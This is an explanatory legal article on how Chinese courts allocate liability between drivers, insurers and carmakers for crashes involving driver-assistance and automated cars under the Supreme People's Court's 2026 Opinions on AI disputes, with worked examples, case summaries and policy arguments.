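# Liability for accidents involving self-driving and driver-assistance cars under the Chinese Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions on AI disputes

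## The Opinions and the law they rest on

China has no national statute on who pays when a car that steers itself injures someone. Its courts decide such cases under the ordinary law of road accidents and defective products. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, issued guidance on these cases in its Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law (the Opinions). Most of the Opinions deal with other matters, such as cloned voices and court filings that lawyers draft with AI. One article (the vehicle article) covers road accidents, and it applies existing law instead of creating a new kind of liability.

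The vehicle article covers cars with driver assistance and cars with automated driving. A driver-assistance system steers, brakes or accelerates while a human watches the road and remains the driver. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task under stated conditions. Who pays after a crash depends partly on which system was in use and partly on two bodies of law that don't mention either system.

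### How the Opinions came about

The Supreme People's Court sits above three tiers of local courts. It hears appeals, but much of its influence comes from general rules that it writes for the lower courts outside any particular case. Chinese judgments do not bind later courts in the way that common-law precedents do, as the law firm King & Wood notes in Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026). The exception is a small set of "guiding cases", which the Supreme People's Court designates and which lower courts should follow. Lower courts therefore get from written rules much of the guidance that common-law courts get from precedent.

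The court began work on the Opinions in 2025, when it set up a drafting group. According to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) in the court's own newspaper, People's Court Daily (人民法院报), the drafters reviewed the AI questions that judges most often sent to an internal advice platform, collected rules from decided cases, looked at foreign law, and consulted local courts, industry, academics and government departments. In March 2026 a senior judge, Li Jian, confirmed that a text was coming and favoured a cautious, case-by-case approach, according to MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026). Cao's *China’s supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (2026) reports that the court announced the project again at a press conference in April.

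The draft then went to the Adjudication Committee, the court's highest decision-making body, which read it line by line and asked for changes. The committee wanted the draft to be tougher on crime, so the drafters added an article on criminal liability. Under that article, for example, a driver who turns on driver assistance, uses an unauthorised device to defeat its monitoring and causes an accident may be prosecuted. The drafters deliberately left out some questions because they saw no consensus, the best known being copyright in AI output.

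The finished text took effect on the day of publication. It has 24 articles in five parts, according to the court's launch statement, 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). Articles 1 and 2 state aims and principles. Articles 3 to 11 deal with civil wrongs and include the two provisions that matter most for cars, the vehicle article and the AI-product article, which sets out how courts should judge whether an AI product is defective. Articles 12 to 16 cover intellectual property, Articles 17 to 20 cover procedure and crime, and Articles 21 to 24 cover the courts' own working arrangements. On the day the Opinions were published, Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, and other officials also published an "Understanding and Application" text that explains the articles (the official commentary). It is not part of the Opinions, but judges and lawyers will read the two together.

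### What weight the Opinions carry

The Supreme People's Court issues general rules in more than one form, and the form determines how a judge may use them. The most authoritative form is the judicial interpretation, which bears the serial mark Fashi. Under the court's own 2007 rules, an interpretation has legal force, and a judge who bases a decision on one must cite it. The Legislative Affairs Commission of the national legislature's standing committee reviews interpretations and may require amendments, according to *Remarks on the Amended Arbitration Law*, a post on the specialist blog Supreme People's Court Monitor. The post adds that it is unclear how far interpretations bind anyone outside the court system.

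The Opinions are a normative document, also known as a judicial policy document, which is something less than a judicial interpretation. Their number is Fafa [2026] No. 10, and the Fafa prefix marks normative documents. Their title also supports this classification, since the 2007 rules reserve a short list of titles for interpretations and "Opinions" is not on it. 人民法院报 reported that a member of the Adjudication Committee used the term "normative document" during the review. The lawyer Sarah Zhao classifies the Opinions the same way in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. She writes that such opinions create no new law but guide courts in applying existing law, and that they "carry significant practical authority".

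The court's 2009 citation rules list statutes, the legislature's interpretations of statutes, judicial interpretations and certain regulations as what a civil judgment may rest on. They do not list the court's normative documents, such as the Opinions, but the court's 2018 guidance on writing reasons lets judges draw on such documents to support their reasoning. The court took the same approach to its 2019 conference minutes on civil and commercial trials, which judges may use in their analysis but may not invoke as the basis of a ruling. A judge deciding a crash case must therefore rest the order on the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, and can use the Opinions' vehicle article only to explain how those statutes apply.

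In daily practice, the two forms probably differ less than this suggests. A lower court that departs from the Opinions can expect an appeal to judges who have read the same document, and Article 22 of the Opinions provides for trial supervision and guidance through selected cases. The difference in legislative review may be narrowing too. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report* (2026), the court's latest annual report to the legislature emphasised bringing normative documents into the system under which the legislature records and reviews them. The form does limit what the Opinions can contain, because a normative document cannot add a new class of defendant or a new compulsory insurance scheme for automated cars. Only legislation can do that, and a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on automated vehicles had its first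 reading in August 2026.

### Article 3: no liability without fault, unless a statute says otherwise

Chinese law has three bases for holding someone liable for harm. Under ordinary fault liability, the victim has to show that the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly. Under presumed fault, the defendant has to show that it did not. The Personal Information Protection Law applies this rule to companies that mishandle personal data. Under no-fault liability, the defendant can be liable even if it was not at fault. Presumed fault and no-fault liability apply only where a statute provides for them.

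Article 3 of the Opinions carries this scheme over to AI. Courts are to apply the Civil Code and other statutes, among which the article names the Product Quality Law and the Road Traffic Safety Law. Where no statute clearly prescribes no-fault liability or presumed fault, the court must use the general fault rule in Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code. The article goes on to list what a judge should weigh in deciding whether somebody was at fault, and how badly:

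- the setting in which the AI was in use, how autonomous it was, how transparent the technology and the information about it were, and how large and widespread the potential risks were;
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

The court's stated reason was to avoid imposing so much liability on a young industry that companies lose the will to innovate, according to People's Daily (人民日报, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》平衡保护个人信息权益与人工智能产业发展*, 2026). Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told the state broadcaster that the most contested issue in the drafting was the fear that any rules would hold technology back (央视新闻, *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！*, 2026). But the Adjudication Committee also insisted, according to 人民法院报, that companies cannot take the profits without bearing any of the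 responsibility.

The fault rule applies less widely to cars than to chatbots, because statutes set other rules for cars. In *规则转译* (2026), an article in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), the law professor Sun Haoliang writes that an automated car belongs under product liability because it is a physical thing that can directly injure people and damage property, while generative AI mainly puts out information. Product liability does not require the producer to be at fault, and road-accident law has a stricter rule for drivers who hit pedestrians. Article 3 changes neither, so its fault rule matters in a car case mainly when the defendant is neither on the driver's side of the accident nor the producer or seller of the product.

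### Traffic-accident liability

Article 1208 of the Civil Code makes compensation for motor-vehicle accidents subject to the road traffic safety statutes and the Code itself. The operative rule is Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which determines compensation in steps.

Every motor vehicle must carry compulsory third-party insurance, which pays the victim first, up to the policy limit. If the loss is larger, Article 76 divides the remainder according to the type of collision. When two motor vehicles collide, the driver at fault pays, and if both were at fault, they share the loss in proportion. When a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or a cyclist, the motor vehicle's side owes the whole remainder unless there is evidence that the pedestrian or cyclist was at fault, in which case the court reduces the sum in proportion to that fault. A driver who did nothing wrong still owes something,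 up to a tenth of the remainder. The driver's side owes nothing only if the victim caused the collision on purpose.

For example, a cyclist might still have 300,000 yuan of uncompensated loss after the compulsory insurer has paid. If the cyclist rode correctly, the car's side owes all 300,000. If the cyclist ran a red light and the court finds the two equally to blame, the car's side might owe around 150,000. If the driver was blameless, it owes at most 30,000. If the victim had been in another car, a blameless driver would owe nothing.

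Under Article 1213 of the Civil Code, any voluntary insurance on the car pays before the driver does. Under Article 1209, "the motor vehicle's side" is the person using the car if that person has rented or borrowed it, and the owner is liable only for the owner's own fault. The scheme does not include the manufacturer. It assumes a person at the wheel whose conduct a court can judge. Victims get money fairly quickly because they do not have to show what went wrong inside the car.

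### Product liability

A victim's claim against the manufacturer falls under a different chapter of the Civil Code. Article 1202 makes a producer liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. This liability is strict and, as Chambers explains, applies whether or not the producer was careless. A defect is an unreasonable danger in the product or a failure to meet a mandatory safety standard.

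Under Article 1203, the victim may claim from either the producer or the seller without proving that either was at fault. Whichever of them pays then has a right of recourse, meaning it can recover the money from the party finally responsible. A dealer who has paid can recover from the manufacturer if the defect came from the factory, and a manufacturer who has paid can recover from the dealer if the dealer's own fault caused the defect, for example through a botched installation before delivery. If a third party such as a transport company caused the defect, whoever paid can recover from that third party.

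Any injured person can claim under these articles, so a pedestrian who has never dealt with the carmaker has the same claim as the car's owner. But the victim has to prove a defect, a loss, and a causal link between the two, which is much more than Article 76 requires. A driver's mistake usually leaves evidence that police can see at the roadside, but a fault in driving software may leave none outside the car's own data.

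The two regimes overlap whenever a defective car is in a collision, and courts apply both under the vehicle article. According to the official commentary quoted in *读懂最高法新规* (安, 2026), courts first apply the traffic rules to determine what each party to the accident owes, and then apply product liability or general tort law to determine who within each side finally bears the cost.

### The levels of automation

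Engineers grade cars by how much of the driving the system does. *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）* (沈, 2024), a Japanese-language study of Chinese accident law, notes that China's classification standard, GB/T 40429-2021, has six levels and draws on the American standard SAE J3016.

| Level | Chinese name, in English | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Emergency assistance | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
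| 1 | Partial driver assistance | Drives, with help in either steering or speed | Cruise control that keeps its distance |
| 2 | Combined driver assistance | Watches the road throughout and remains the driver | Lane-centring together with adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Conditionally automated driving | Takes over when the system asks | A traffic-jam system on an expressway |
| 4 | Highly automated driving | Nothing, within the system's approved area and conditions | A robotaxi in a mapped district |
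| 5 | Fully automated driving | Nothing, anywhere | None on sale |

For the law of accidents, the important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 3. On an expressway, a Level 2 car can hold its lane and keep its distance from the lorry ahead, but the driver must keep watching and must brake if the system misses a stationary vehicle. A mandatory national standard, GB 47955-2026, includes this duty in its definition of combined driver assistance, under which the system helps with steering and speed on the premise that the driver continuously observes the traffic and controls the vehicle. The standard takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to 刘 (2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, a report for National Business Daily. In a slow jam, on a stretch of road where a Level 3 system may operate, the system drives and watches the traffic, and the driver's duty is reduced to taking the wheel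 when the system calls for it.

In everyday use, "intelligent driving" can mean almost anything, which blurs the line between driver assistance and automated driving. Zhang Ning, a vice-president of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, told the same newspaper that nobody should call a function below Level 3 automated driving (刘). The distinction matters under Article 76 because at Level 2 there is always a driver whose fault a court can weigh, while at Level 3 the person in the driver's seat may have done nothing wrong when the system is driving.

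Cases of that second kind are still rare because there are few Level 3 cars. In November 2023, four ministries opened a pilot scheme for Level 3 and Level 4 cars that required a safety operator in the driver's seat (段, 王 and colleagues, 2023, *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*). 赵, 崔 and 刘 (2026), whose research had support from the carmaker Changan and other companies in the field, report that by September 2026 regulators had admitted the first Level 3 models to the pilot, and Level 4 robotaxis and driverless delivery vehicles were in regular trial operation. Level 2 systems, meanwhile, were spreading quickly through new passenger cars in every price range. So for the next few years, most of the crashes that reach Chinese courts under the vehicle article will probably involve a human who was supposed to be watching the road.

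## The court's position: existing law applies to automated cars

The Supreme People's Court's position is that courts should apply the existing rules on traffic accidents and defective products to automated and driver-assistance cars until a statute makes special provision for the harm they cause. The official commentary states this directly in a passage that 安 reports, and the vehicle article takes the same approach.

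### The rules in the vehicle article

The article on vehicles appears to be Article 11, the last in the part on civil wrongs, judging by the order in which the court's launch statement lists that part's topics. It opens with the general rule that when an automated car or a car with driver assistance causes harm in a road accident, compensation is due under the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law. The rule is the same for both kinds of car, so a robotaxi and a family saloon with lane-centring both come under Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law.

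If a defect in the car caused the accident, a party may claim compensation from the producer or the seller under the Civil Code's chapter on product liability, and the court should uphold the claim. The Chinese text uses the term "a party" (当事人) rather than "the victim", so the wording is wide enough to include the car's own driver as well as a pedestrian.

Under a further rule, if a defect and a driver's mistake together cause the same harm, the claimant may seek compensation from the driver and from the producer or seller at the same time. The rule refers to Article 1172 of the Civil Code, under which each wrongdoer owes only its own share of the loss. Unlike the general rule, it applies only to cars with driver assistance. 央视新闻 explains that most current cases involve such cars. That is unsurprising, since 70.5% of new cars in 2026 had Level 2 systems, according to an industry ministry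 official cited by 法治日报.

The advertising rule covers producers and sellers that make false or misleading claims about a car's automation level, intelligence, performance or uses. Consumers harmed by these claims can sue under the Civil Code and the consumer protection law. The court had in mind companies that sell driver assistance as "automated driving", a practice that encourages buyers to stop paying attention.

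Under the data rule, a court that needs to find out why an accident happened may require whoever controls the car's data, such as the producer, seller or operator, to hand over the event records. These records are the data the car stored about what the driving system and the driver did before and during the crash. They must be true and complete, but the court may ask only for what the case needs.

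Article 20 of the Opinions separately covers the criminal liability of drivers who defeat driver-assistance monitoring. The official commentary describes drivers who play with their phones or sleep while the system is on, and others who buy devices that let them keep their hands off the wheel for long periods. Article 20 applies only where the conduct is already a crime, so it creates no new offence. It builds on Guiding Case 271, in which the court treated a drunk man who had turned on driver assistance as the driver. In a civil case, a judge would presumably count the same conduct as fault by the driver.

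### The two steps

Under the official commentary, a court first decides what each party to the accident owes, counting a car as one party regardless of what went wrong inside it. The court then decides who within each party finally bears the cost.

Suppose a driver using driver assistance on a city street at dusk glances down at a phone. A cyclist ahead, riding correctly, slows for a junction. A software fault prevents the car's brake-assist function from reacting to bicycles in poor light, and the car hits the cyclist, whose losses come to 1 million yuan.

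In the first step, the court compares the cyclist with the car's side. The cyclist did nothing wrong, so the car's side owes the full million yuan. The compulsory insurer might pay 200,000 and the driver's voluntary insurer another 500,000, leaving the driver to pay 300,000. The cyclist does not have to prove the software fault or even know about it.

In the second step, the court asks why the car failed to stop. If the brake-assist function had worked properly and the driver had not been looking, the driver and the insurers would bear the loss. Here the function was defective, so the carmaker must bear part of the loss under product liability. If the court attributes half of the harm to the defect, the carmaker ultimately bears 500,000 yuan, and those who paid the cyclist can recover that sum from it.

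If a garage had instead caused the fault by misaligning the car's camera during a repair, the court would apply ordinary tort law, because the garage neither produced nor sold the car. The garage would have to pay only if it had been careless.

Judges at the Beijing Financial Court described much the same order of payment in an interview with China National Radio (央广网), *智能驾驶发生交通事故谁来赔？* (2026). They were discussing a simulated case in which a borrowed Level 3 car seriously injures a pedestrian while its system is active. In their view, the compulsory insurer pays first, the voluntary insurer second and the car's side last, even if the driving system may be defective. An insurer cannot refuse to pay on the ground that the carmaker has already answered to the authorities for the traffic violation. Insurers, owners and drivers who have paid have recourse against the carmaker if it is ultimately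 responsible.

The same judges said that product liability does not make the carmaker the first party that must pay the victim. This is slightly at odds with the vehicle article, which lets a victim claim directly from the carmaker. But the judges were addressing insurers' excuses for not paying, so they probably meant only that a victim should not have to wait while others argue about the carmaker's responsibility. Their view does not bind other courts.

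A joint suit allows a court to take both steps in one case. The cyclist names the driver and the carmaker as defendants, and a single judgment can settle what each owes. According to the official commentary, this matters most when the driver has no money and the insurance does not cover the loss. In the example, a driver with no money would leave the cyclist 300,000 yuan short, and a carmaker in the same suit could cover at least some of that. The commentary adds that the prospect of being sued gives companies a reason to make their products safer.

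The method is harder to apply when the driver did nothing wrong. Suppose the driver was watching the road and braked in time, but the software fault cut the braking force. Article 76 limits what a blameless driver's side owes to a tenth of the loss left after compulsory insurance. Much then depends on whether the driver's side counts as blameless in the first step when the car is defective. If so, the cyclist has to prove the defect to recover most of the money; otherwise, the driver must pay in full for the software fault and then pursue the carmaker. The Beijing judges' view that a defect does not change the order of payment suggests that the car's side would pay in full, but the driver in their simulated case was also at fault for failing to take over in time.

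### Why the court kept to existing law

The court reasons from the fact that China has no statute on automated driving or, as the launch statement notes, on AI in general. The drafters therefore set out to make full use of existing law. The court did not say explicitly that judges may not legislate, but this is implicit in the commentary, which describes existing law as the answer until a statute provides another.

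That limit was more pressing than usual because on 25 August 2026, thirteen days before the court published the Opinions, the standing committee of the national legislature received the draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law (the draft traffic law) for its first reading. If the court had announced its own liability scheme for automated cars, it would have pre-empted a choice legislators were only beginning to debate.

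People already injured by these cars need compensation before the debate finishes, and in late November 法治日报 was still describing the revision as a draft. Judges have to decide these claims under some rule, and existing law provides a workable one. The insurer pays first, the driver usually owes the rest, and the manufacturer's liability does not depend on carelessness. Pedestrians also get the same basic protection whether or not the car that hit them had driving software.

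Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told 安 that hardly any automated cars were on the road outside tests and demonstration projects. If the court had written detailed special rules for them in 2026, it would have had to guess what kinds of accidents and disputes would arise.

### The questions left open

The court was just as cautious about matters on which it saw no consensus, and it plans to fill those gaps once it has more experience. 人民法院报 reports that the drafting group told the Adjudication Committee it would first guide lower courts through reference cases and answers on the court's internal advice platform, and write firmer rules later. The committee fully endorsed this plan.

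Higher courts can also develop the law by taking over cases from lower courts. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), a second article in 人民法院报, notes that they may do so when a case could establish a rule or calls for a uniform reading of the law. An early dispute over a Level 3 crash would be a natural candidate.

The committee approved of the draft as a whole and wanted judges to protect users, curb AI companies' pursuit of profit and push them to take more responsibility for the safety of their products and services. Those aims would be a good reason to let victims sue carmakers alongside drivers, but the review is weak evidence of what the committee thinks about carmakers. The newspaper's account of it mentions cars only in connection with the criminal rule, and the committee's remark that companies cannot profit without bearing responsibility came up in a discussion of generative AI.

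The court's examples of open questions concern copyright, not cars. Writing in 法治日报, the law professor Sun Haoliang instead places product liability for automated cars among the matters of strong public concern whose legal basis was clear enough for the court to turn into working rules.

Sun is right about the basic scheme, but the vehicle article has no rule on how an automated car's occupant and its manufacturer might share liability, because its rule on joint suits covers only driver assistance. Zhang thinks this is mainly because an automated car has no driver whose driving could be at fault. Zhang does not rule out liability for an occupant who fails to supervise the car, and expects practice to settle the matter.

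### Whether the article adds anything

One objection is that the vehicle article changes nothing, because each of its rules on compensation refers back to law already in force. Before 7 September, a pedestrian injured by defective braking software could sue the carmaker under Article 1202 of the Civil Code and the driver's side under Article 76. Zhang describes the article as pointing to the Civil Code's existing defendants, grounds of liability and remedies. Sun is more favourable and regards the Opinions as translating old rules into new settings, but this would not give victims new rights either.

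The objection describes the victim's rights correctly, but the article adds an answer to an argument that carmakers could make whenever a driver was also at fault. At Level 2 the human remains the driver, so a carmaker could say that the human alone was responsible. 刘 describes a common pattern in which the system tells the driver to take over and switches itself off a second before the collision. The driver is then back in control and seems to be the one to blame. Guiding Case 271 may have made this argument look stronger, since it confirmed that a person who turns on driver assistance is still driving.

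The vehicle article makes that argument much harder to sustain. Under it, a driver's fault and a defect in the car can together cause the same harm, and claims can be brought against both the driver and the car's producer or seller. As Liu concludes, a carmaker does not escape product liability just because the driver was using driver assistance. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, described this to CCTV News as responsibility shared between human and machine, although the producer or seller has to pay the machine's share.

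The headline of 刘's report goes too far in saying that carmakers can no longer shift blame to drivers through a last-second handover. The article has no rule on when a system may switch itself off, so a victim who wants the carmaker to pay still has to persuade the court that the late handover, or whatever led to it, was a defect.

The article should also affect ordinary cases. A judge unsure whether to hear a traffic claim and a product claim together now has the highest court's support for doing so, and a judge who wants the car's event records can cite an express rule when requesting them. Courts in different provinces are more likely to treat similar crashes alike if they all rely on the same text.

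The official commentary presents existing law as the answer only until the legislature passes a special statute, so how long the article will matter depends on the legislature. Existing law may continue to govern driver assistance, however. 刘 reports that under the draft traffic law, the authorities would treat cars that have only driver assistance like cars without automated driving. If that provision passes, most new cars now sold in China will probably remain under the ordinary rules, even if the legislature later writes a separate liability regime for automated cars.

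## Driver or manufacturer: the arguments over who should pay

The vehicle article lets a victim claim from a driver and a carmaker together, but it gives judges considerable discretion over how much each should pay, and legislators are free to divide liability differently. Prosecutors and criminal courts hold the driver responsible as long as the car only assists. Several legal scholars want manufacturers to bear more of the liability. Others worry less about which of the two pays than about liability so high that it holds back a technology that could save lives.

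### The driver is still driving

The firmest statement of the first view is Guiding Case 271, which the Supreme People's Court published on 13 February 2026. It was one of five cases in the court's first set of guiding cases on road-traffic crime.

The defendant, Wang, drove home after drinking near a restaurant in Linping, a district of Hangzhou. 郭 (2026), in *已经醉酒的他将车辆“托付”智驾！*, gives the fullest account of what followed. At about 1:15 in the morning, Wang took the car out again, turned on driver assistance and set a destination. An accessory he had installed kept the system from detecting that nobody was supervising it. He then moved to the front passenger seat and went to sleep. The car drove for about twenty minutes and stopped in the road near its destination, where passers-by found him and called the police. His blood contained 114.5 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres, above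 the criminal threshold of 80. The authorities had already suspended his licence for six months in 2024 for driving after drinking.

Prosecutors charged Wang with dangerous driving, an offence that drunk drivers commit even if they hit no one. On 19 September 2025 the Linping court sentenced him to one month and fifteen days of criminal detention, a short form of custody, and fined him 4,000 yuan.

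The difficult question was whether a man asleep in the passenger seat was driving. The court reasoned that driver-assistance systems have technical limits and cannot guarantee safety on every road, so they help a driver but do not replace one. Whoever turns the system on "is still the one who actually performs the driving tasks", as translated in AFP's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026). The court therefore treated the man as the driver even though he had left the driver's seat and defeated the monitoring.

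A second ruling, in the dangerous-driving case of a defendant named Sun, supports the same rule. It is a reference case, one of more than 5,300 decisions that the court keeps in a library for judges to consult, and ranks below a guiding case. According to the official commentary, as 安 reports it, Article 20 of the Opinions combines the rules from the two cases. A drunk person who turns on driver assistance is as guilty as any other drunk driver.

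Article 20 also goes further than Wang's case, because it can cover a sober driver who uses an accessory to evade the monitoring and so causes an accident.

Lower courts have applied the same idea to drivers who blame the car. In July 2025 a man in Chongqing drank two beers with lunch, told his car to take him to a law office and fell asleep in the driver's seat. The voice system picked the wrong office, in Guangxi, and the car set off along an expressway. *男子醉酒开辅助驾驶却睡着了* (看看新闻, 2026) reports that the car gave repeated alarms over about seven minutes, vibrated the steering wheel and finally stopped in the overtaking lane. On appeal the man argued that the navigation was faulty, that the warnings had failed to stop the car in time and that he had only meant to rest. The appeal court upheld his conviction. The car's data showed that he had pressed the brake, selected drive and switched on the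 assistance himself, and tests found that the car could not have set off on its own.

People who hold this view argue that the driver chooses to turn the system on, knows or should know that it only assists, and is the only person in a position to brake. In another Hangzhou case, a drunk man had climbed into the back seat to sleep. A prosecutor in that case said in 央视新闻's *辅助驾驶≠自动驾驶！* (2026) that the driver always remains responsible for driving and for safety, and that the law will not excuse anyone because a driving system was on.

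Carmakers have an obvious interest in holding drivers responsible. After a similar conviction in Wuhan, the car blogger Wu Pei blamed carmakers and the media for promoting driver-assistance systems in a way that led some owners to mistake them for full automation. Zeng Qinglin, general manager of the car brand Yijing, disagreed. 快科技's *奕境总经理谈首例醉驾智驾获刑案* (2026) reports him as saying that people with little respect for the law will risk drink-driving in any car, with or without driving software.

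Zeng is probably right about many drunk drivers, but these are the easiest cases for the first view, because someone who goes to sleep drunk in a moving car is at fault however automated the car is. A harder case is a sober driver who means to watch the road but whose attention lapses after forty uneventful minutes.

### Why the criminal cases do not settle who pays

Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) summarised Case 271 as meaning that drivers keep "full responsibility" for safe driving. The case did not decide that drivers must also pay all of the compensation, although readers could easily take the phrase that way.

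The court had to decide whether Wang was driving while drunk. Wang's car hit nobody, so there was no loss to divide, and the carmaker was not a party. A civil court has to decide what caused an injury and whether more than one person is liable for it. A driver's guilt does not establish whether the car was defective, so a civil court could still find that the driver and a brake defect together caused the injury.

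In another case from the same set, the Supreme People's Court distinguishes responsibility assigned by traffic police from criminal responsibility. When a driver flees after a crash, police may assign that driver full or main responsibility for the accident because of the flight. 人民日报's *辅助驾驶，车主不能免责！* (2026) explains that under Guiding Case 269, a criminal court may not simply adopt that finding. The court must determine what caused the accident, without counting a flight that neither caused the crash nor made it worse. Case 269 concerns police findings in criminal trials, but a civil court has just as much reason to examine the facts before relying on how another body of law classifies the driver.

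Cases with victims can raise both criminal and civil liability. In February 2026, a very drunk driver in Hunan fell asleep with the system on, and the car hit a three-wheeled motorcycle, injuring both people on it. Police gave the driver main responsibility and the motorcyclist secondary responsibility. The driver compensated both victims and obtained their forgiveness, which the criminal court treated as a reason for leniency. It sentenced him to three months' detention. The reasoning that 郭 reports concerns only the driver's conduct, and the conviction would not stop a civil court from finding that the car should have detected the motorcycle and failed to. In a Jiangsu case that Internet Info Agency (2026) describes, a drunk driver slept for more than 100 kilometres before the car stopped on an expressway and other vehicles collided. The court imposed detention and a fine, and also ordered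 civil compensation.

Victims of drunk drivers may have the most to gain from a claim against the manufacturer. Voluntary motor policies in China generally exclude drink-driving, so once the compulsory insurance runs out, the driver may be unable to pay the rest. The victim would still have to prove a defect, but Case 271 would not bar the claim because, as 刘 notes, it concerns criminal responsibility.

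### The case for charging manufacturers more

The economic argument for putting more of the cost on manufacturers predates driving software. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This principle can favor manufacturer liability because a manufacturer can change the software in every car it has sold, while a driver who stays alert can prevent a crash only on that journey.

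Suppose a carmaker could fit a better attention monitor for 300 yuan a car, or 300 million yuan for a million cars. Over the life of those cars, the monitor would prevent 1,000 crashes that each cost 500,000 yuan. That would save society 500 million yuan, so the monitor is worth fitting. If drivers and their insurers pay for every crash, the carmaker spends 300 million yuan and saves nothing. If the carmaker bears half of each loss, it saves 250 million yuan, which is less than the monitors cost. It comes out ahead only if it bears more than 60% of each loss.

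The example is weaker because carmakers also worry about recalls, regulators and their reputation, and a mandatory standard could require the monitor. But it still shows why people who care about prevention don't think it is enough to make the carmaker pay part of the loss. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, a court that cannot tell how much each wrongdoer contributed divides the loss equally, and an equal share may be too small to change a design decision.

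Manufacturers also know more than drivers, because they have the crash data and can see patterns across a whole fleet. Ji Xuehong of North China University of Technology has therefore proposed that the better-informed party carry more of the burden of proof. Manufacturers can also spread the cost. A 500,000-yuan judgment can ruin a family, but a manufacturer that sells a million cars can cover a thousand such judgments by adding 500 yuan to the price of each car.

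Loss-spreading is a weaker reason to make manufacturers pay than it seems, because compulsory and voluntary insurance already spread losses over millions of motorists and pay without anyone having to prove a defect. This leaves only losses above the policy limits and losses that insurers refuse to cover. These matter a great deal to the few victims affected, but they do not justify moving every loss to the manufacturer.

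Some Chinese criminal lawyers have reached a similar position by different reasoning, though they write about automated cars. In *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* (2022), Pi Yong argues that the law should not demand too much of the person in the driver's seat. That person has to help prevent accidents while the system is in control, but should not be guilty of causing a traffic accident for failing to take over, or for taking over too late to change the outcome, unless a statute specifically says so. Pi wants a new system of criminal responsibility centred on the producer, covering production and the car's whole time in use.

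Wei Chao, a lecturer at Soochow University, argues in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责* (2024) that a person using an automated car may rely on it to obey the traffic rules and so cannot foresee that it will break them. In Wei's view, a manufacturer that sells a badly designed system has breached its duty of care. Wei adds that the manufacturer cannot defend itself by saying that nobody can see how the algorithm reaches its decisions, because negligence does not require it to have foreseen the exact chain of events.

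Neither argument applies directly to a compensation claim, which does not require the manufacturer to be at fault. Both are also hard to apply to Level 2, because Wei's user may trust the car since it is supposed to do the driving, whereas a Level 2 driver has been told not to. *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任*, an article on crimes involving driver assistance, is a closer fit. It identifies technical defects and errors in human-machine interaction as two new sources of accidents. Suppliers and carmakers may answer for the first and drivers for the second. Even for interaction errors, the article proposes using the principle of trust to limit how much a driver has to watch for, and examining whether the driver actually failed in a duty to take over.

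The main dispute is over the second category. If a car brakes for a shadow, the system is plainly at fault. If a driver fails to notice that the car has not detected a stationary lorry, the lapse is the driver's, but the manufacturer designed a task in which such lapses are likely.

### How well people supervise machines

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth, who was studying why British radar operators missed submarines, had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour, even though they had nothing else to do and knew exactly what to look for.

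Automation makes the problem worse in a way the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave the human to handle whatever the machine cannot, so the operator gets less practice but still has to step in when the situation is unusual and time is short. A Level 2 driver is in this position, because the car can handle an empty expressway but needs the driver to respond to an overturned lorry.

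Field evidence from cars supports this. In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, reported on a month-long trial with MIT. Drivers of a Volvo with lane-centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Only ten people drove that car, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The increase is still worrying, because drivers seem to have learned with practice that the system usually works, rather than learning its limits.

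Chinese safety advice is consistent with much of this. The 央视新闻 report that carried the prosecutor's statement also warned that relying on adaptive cruise control can dull a driver's skills and reactions, and that automation tempts drivers to relax and let their attention wander. This is advice to motorists, not research, but it fits poorly with the claim that the driver is always responsible, because if the product tends to make drivers inattentive, their inattention is partly a foreseeable effect of using it.

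Defenders of driver responsibility reply, reasonably, that a tedious task can still be a duty, as it is for lorry drivers on night shifts, and that a driver who finds watching too dull can turn the system off. They also worry that drivers would have less reason to stay alert if every lapse were blamed on the manufacturer. This worry is probably overstated, since a driver who stops watching still risks death and prosecution, whoever pays the victim. A court can also hold the manufacturer liable without excusing the driver, because a legal system can require care from both.

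The research therefore supports asking whether the manufacturer took predictable human weakness into account, for instance with an attention monitor that works or a takeover warning that leaves time to react. It does not go as far as showing that the manufacturer should pay. In the Chongqing case the system did escalate its warnings and stop the car, and the appeal court relied on that in rejecting the driver's complaint. The case for shifting some of the cost to the manufacturer would be much stronger if a system gave no warning for ten minutes while its driver looked at a phone.

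### The fear of slowing the technology

The third view is that human drivers kill so many people that any rule delaying automated cars leads to more deaths, even if it compensates a few victims more generously in the meantime. 周 (2025), a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, expects automated driving to prevent many accidents caused by human error, and cites a World Health Organization figure that attributes 90% of crashes to human failings. Automated cars could also carry children, elderly and disabled people, and people who have been drinking. Wang, asleep in the passenger seat, was trying to use a Level 2 car for something that a Level 4 car might one day do safely.

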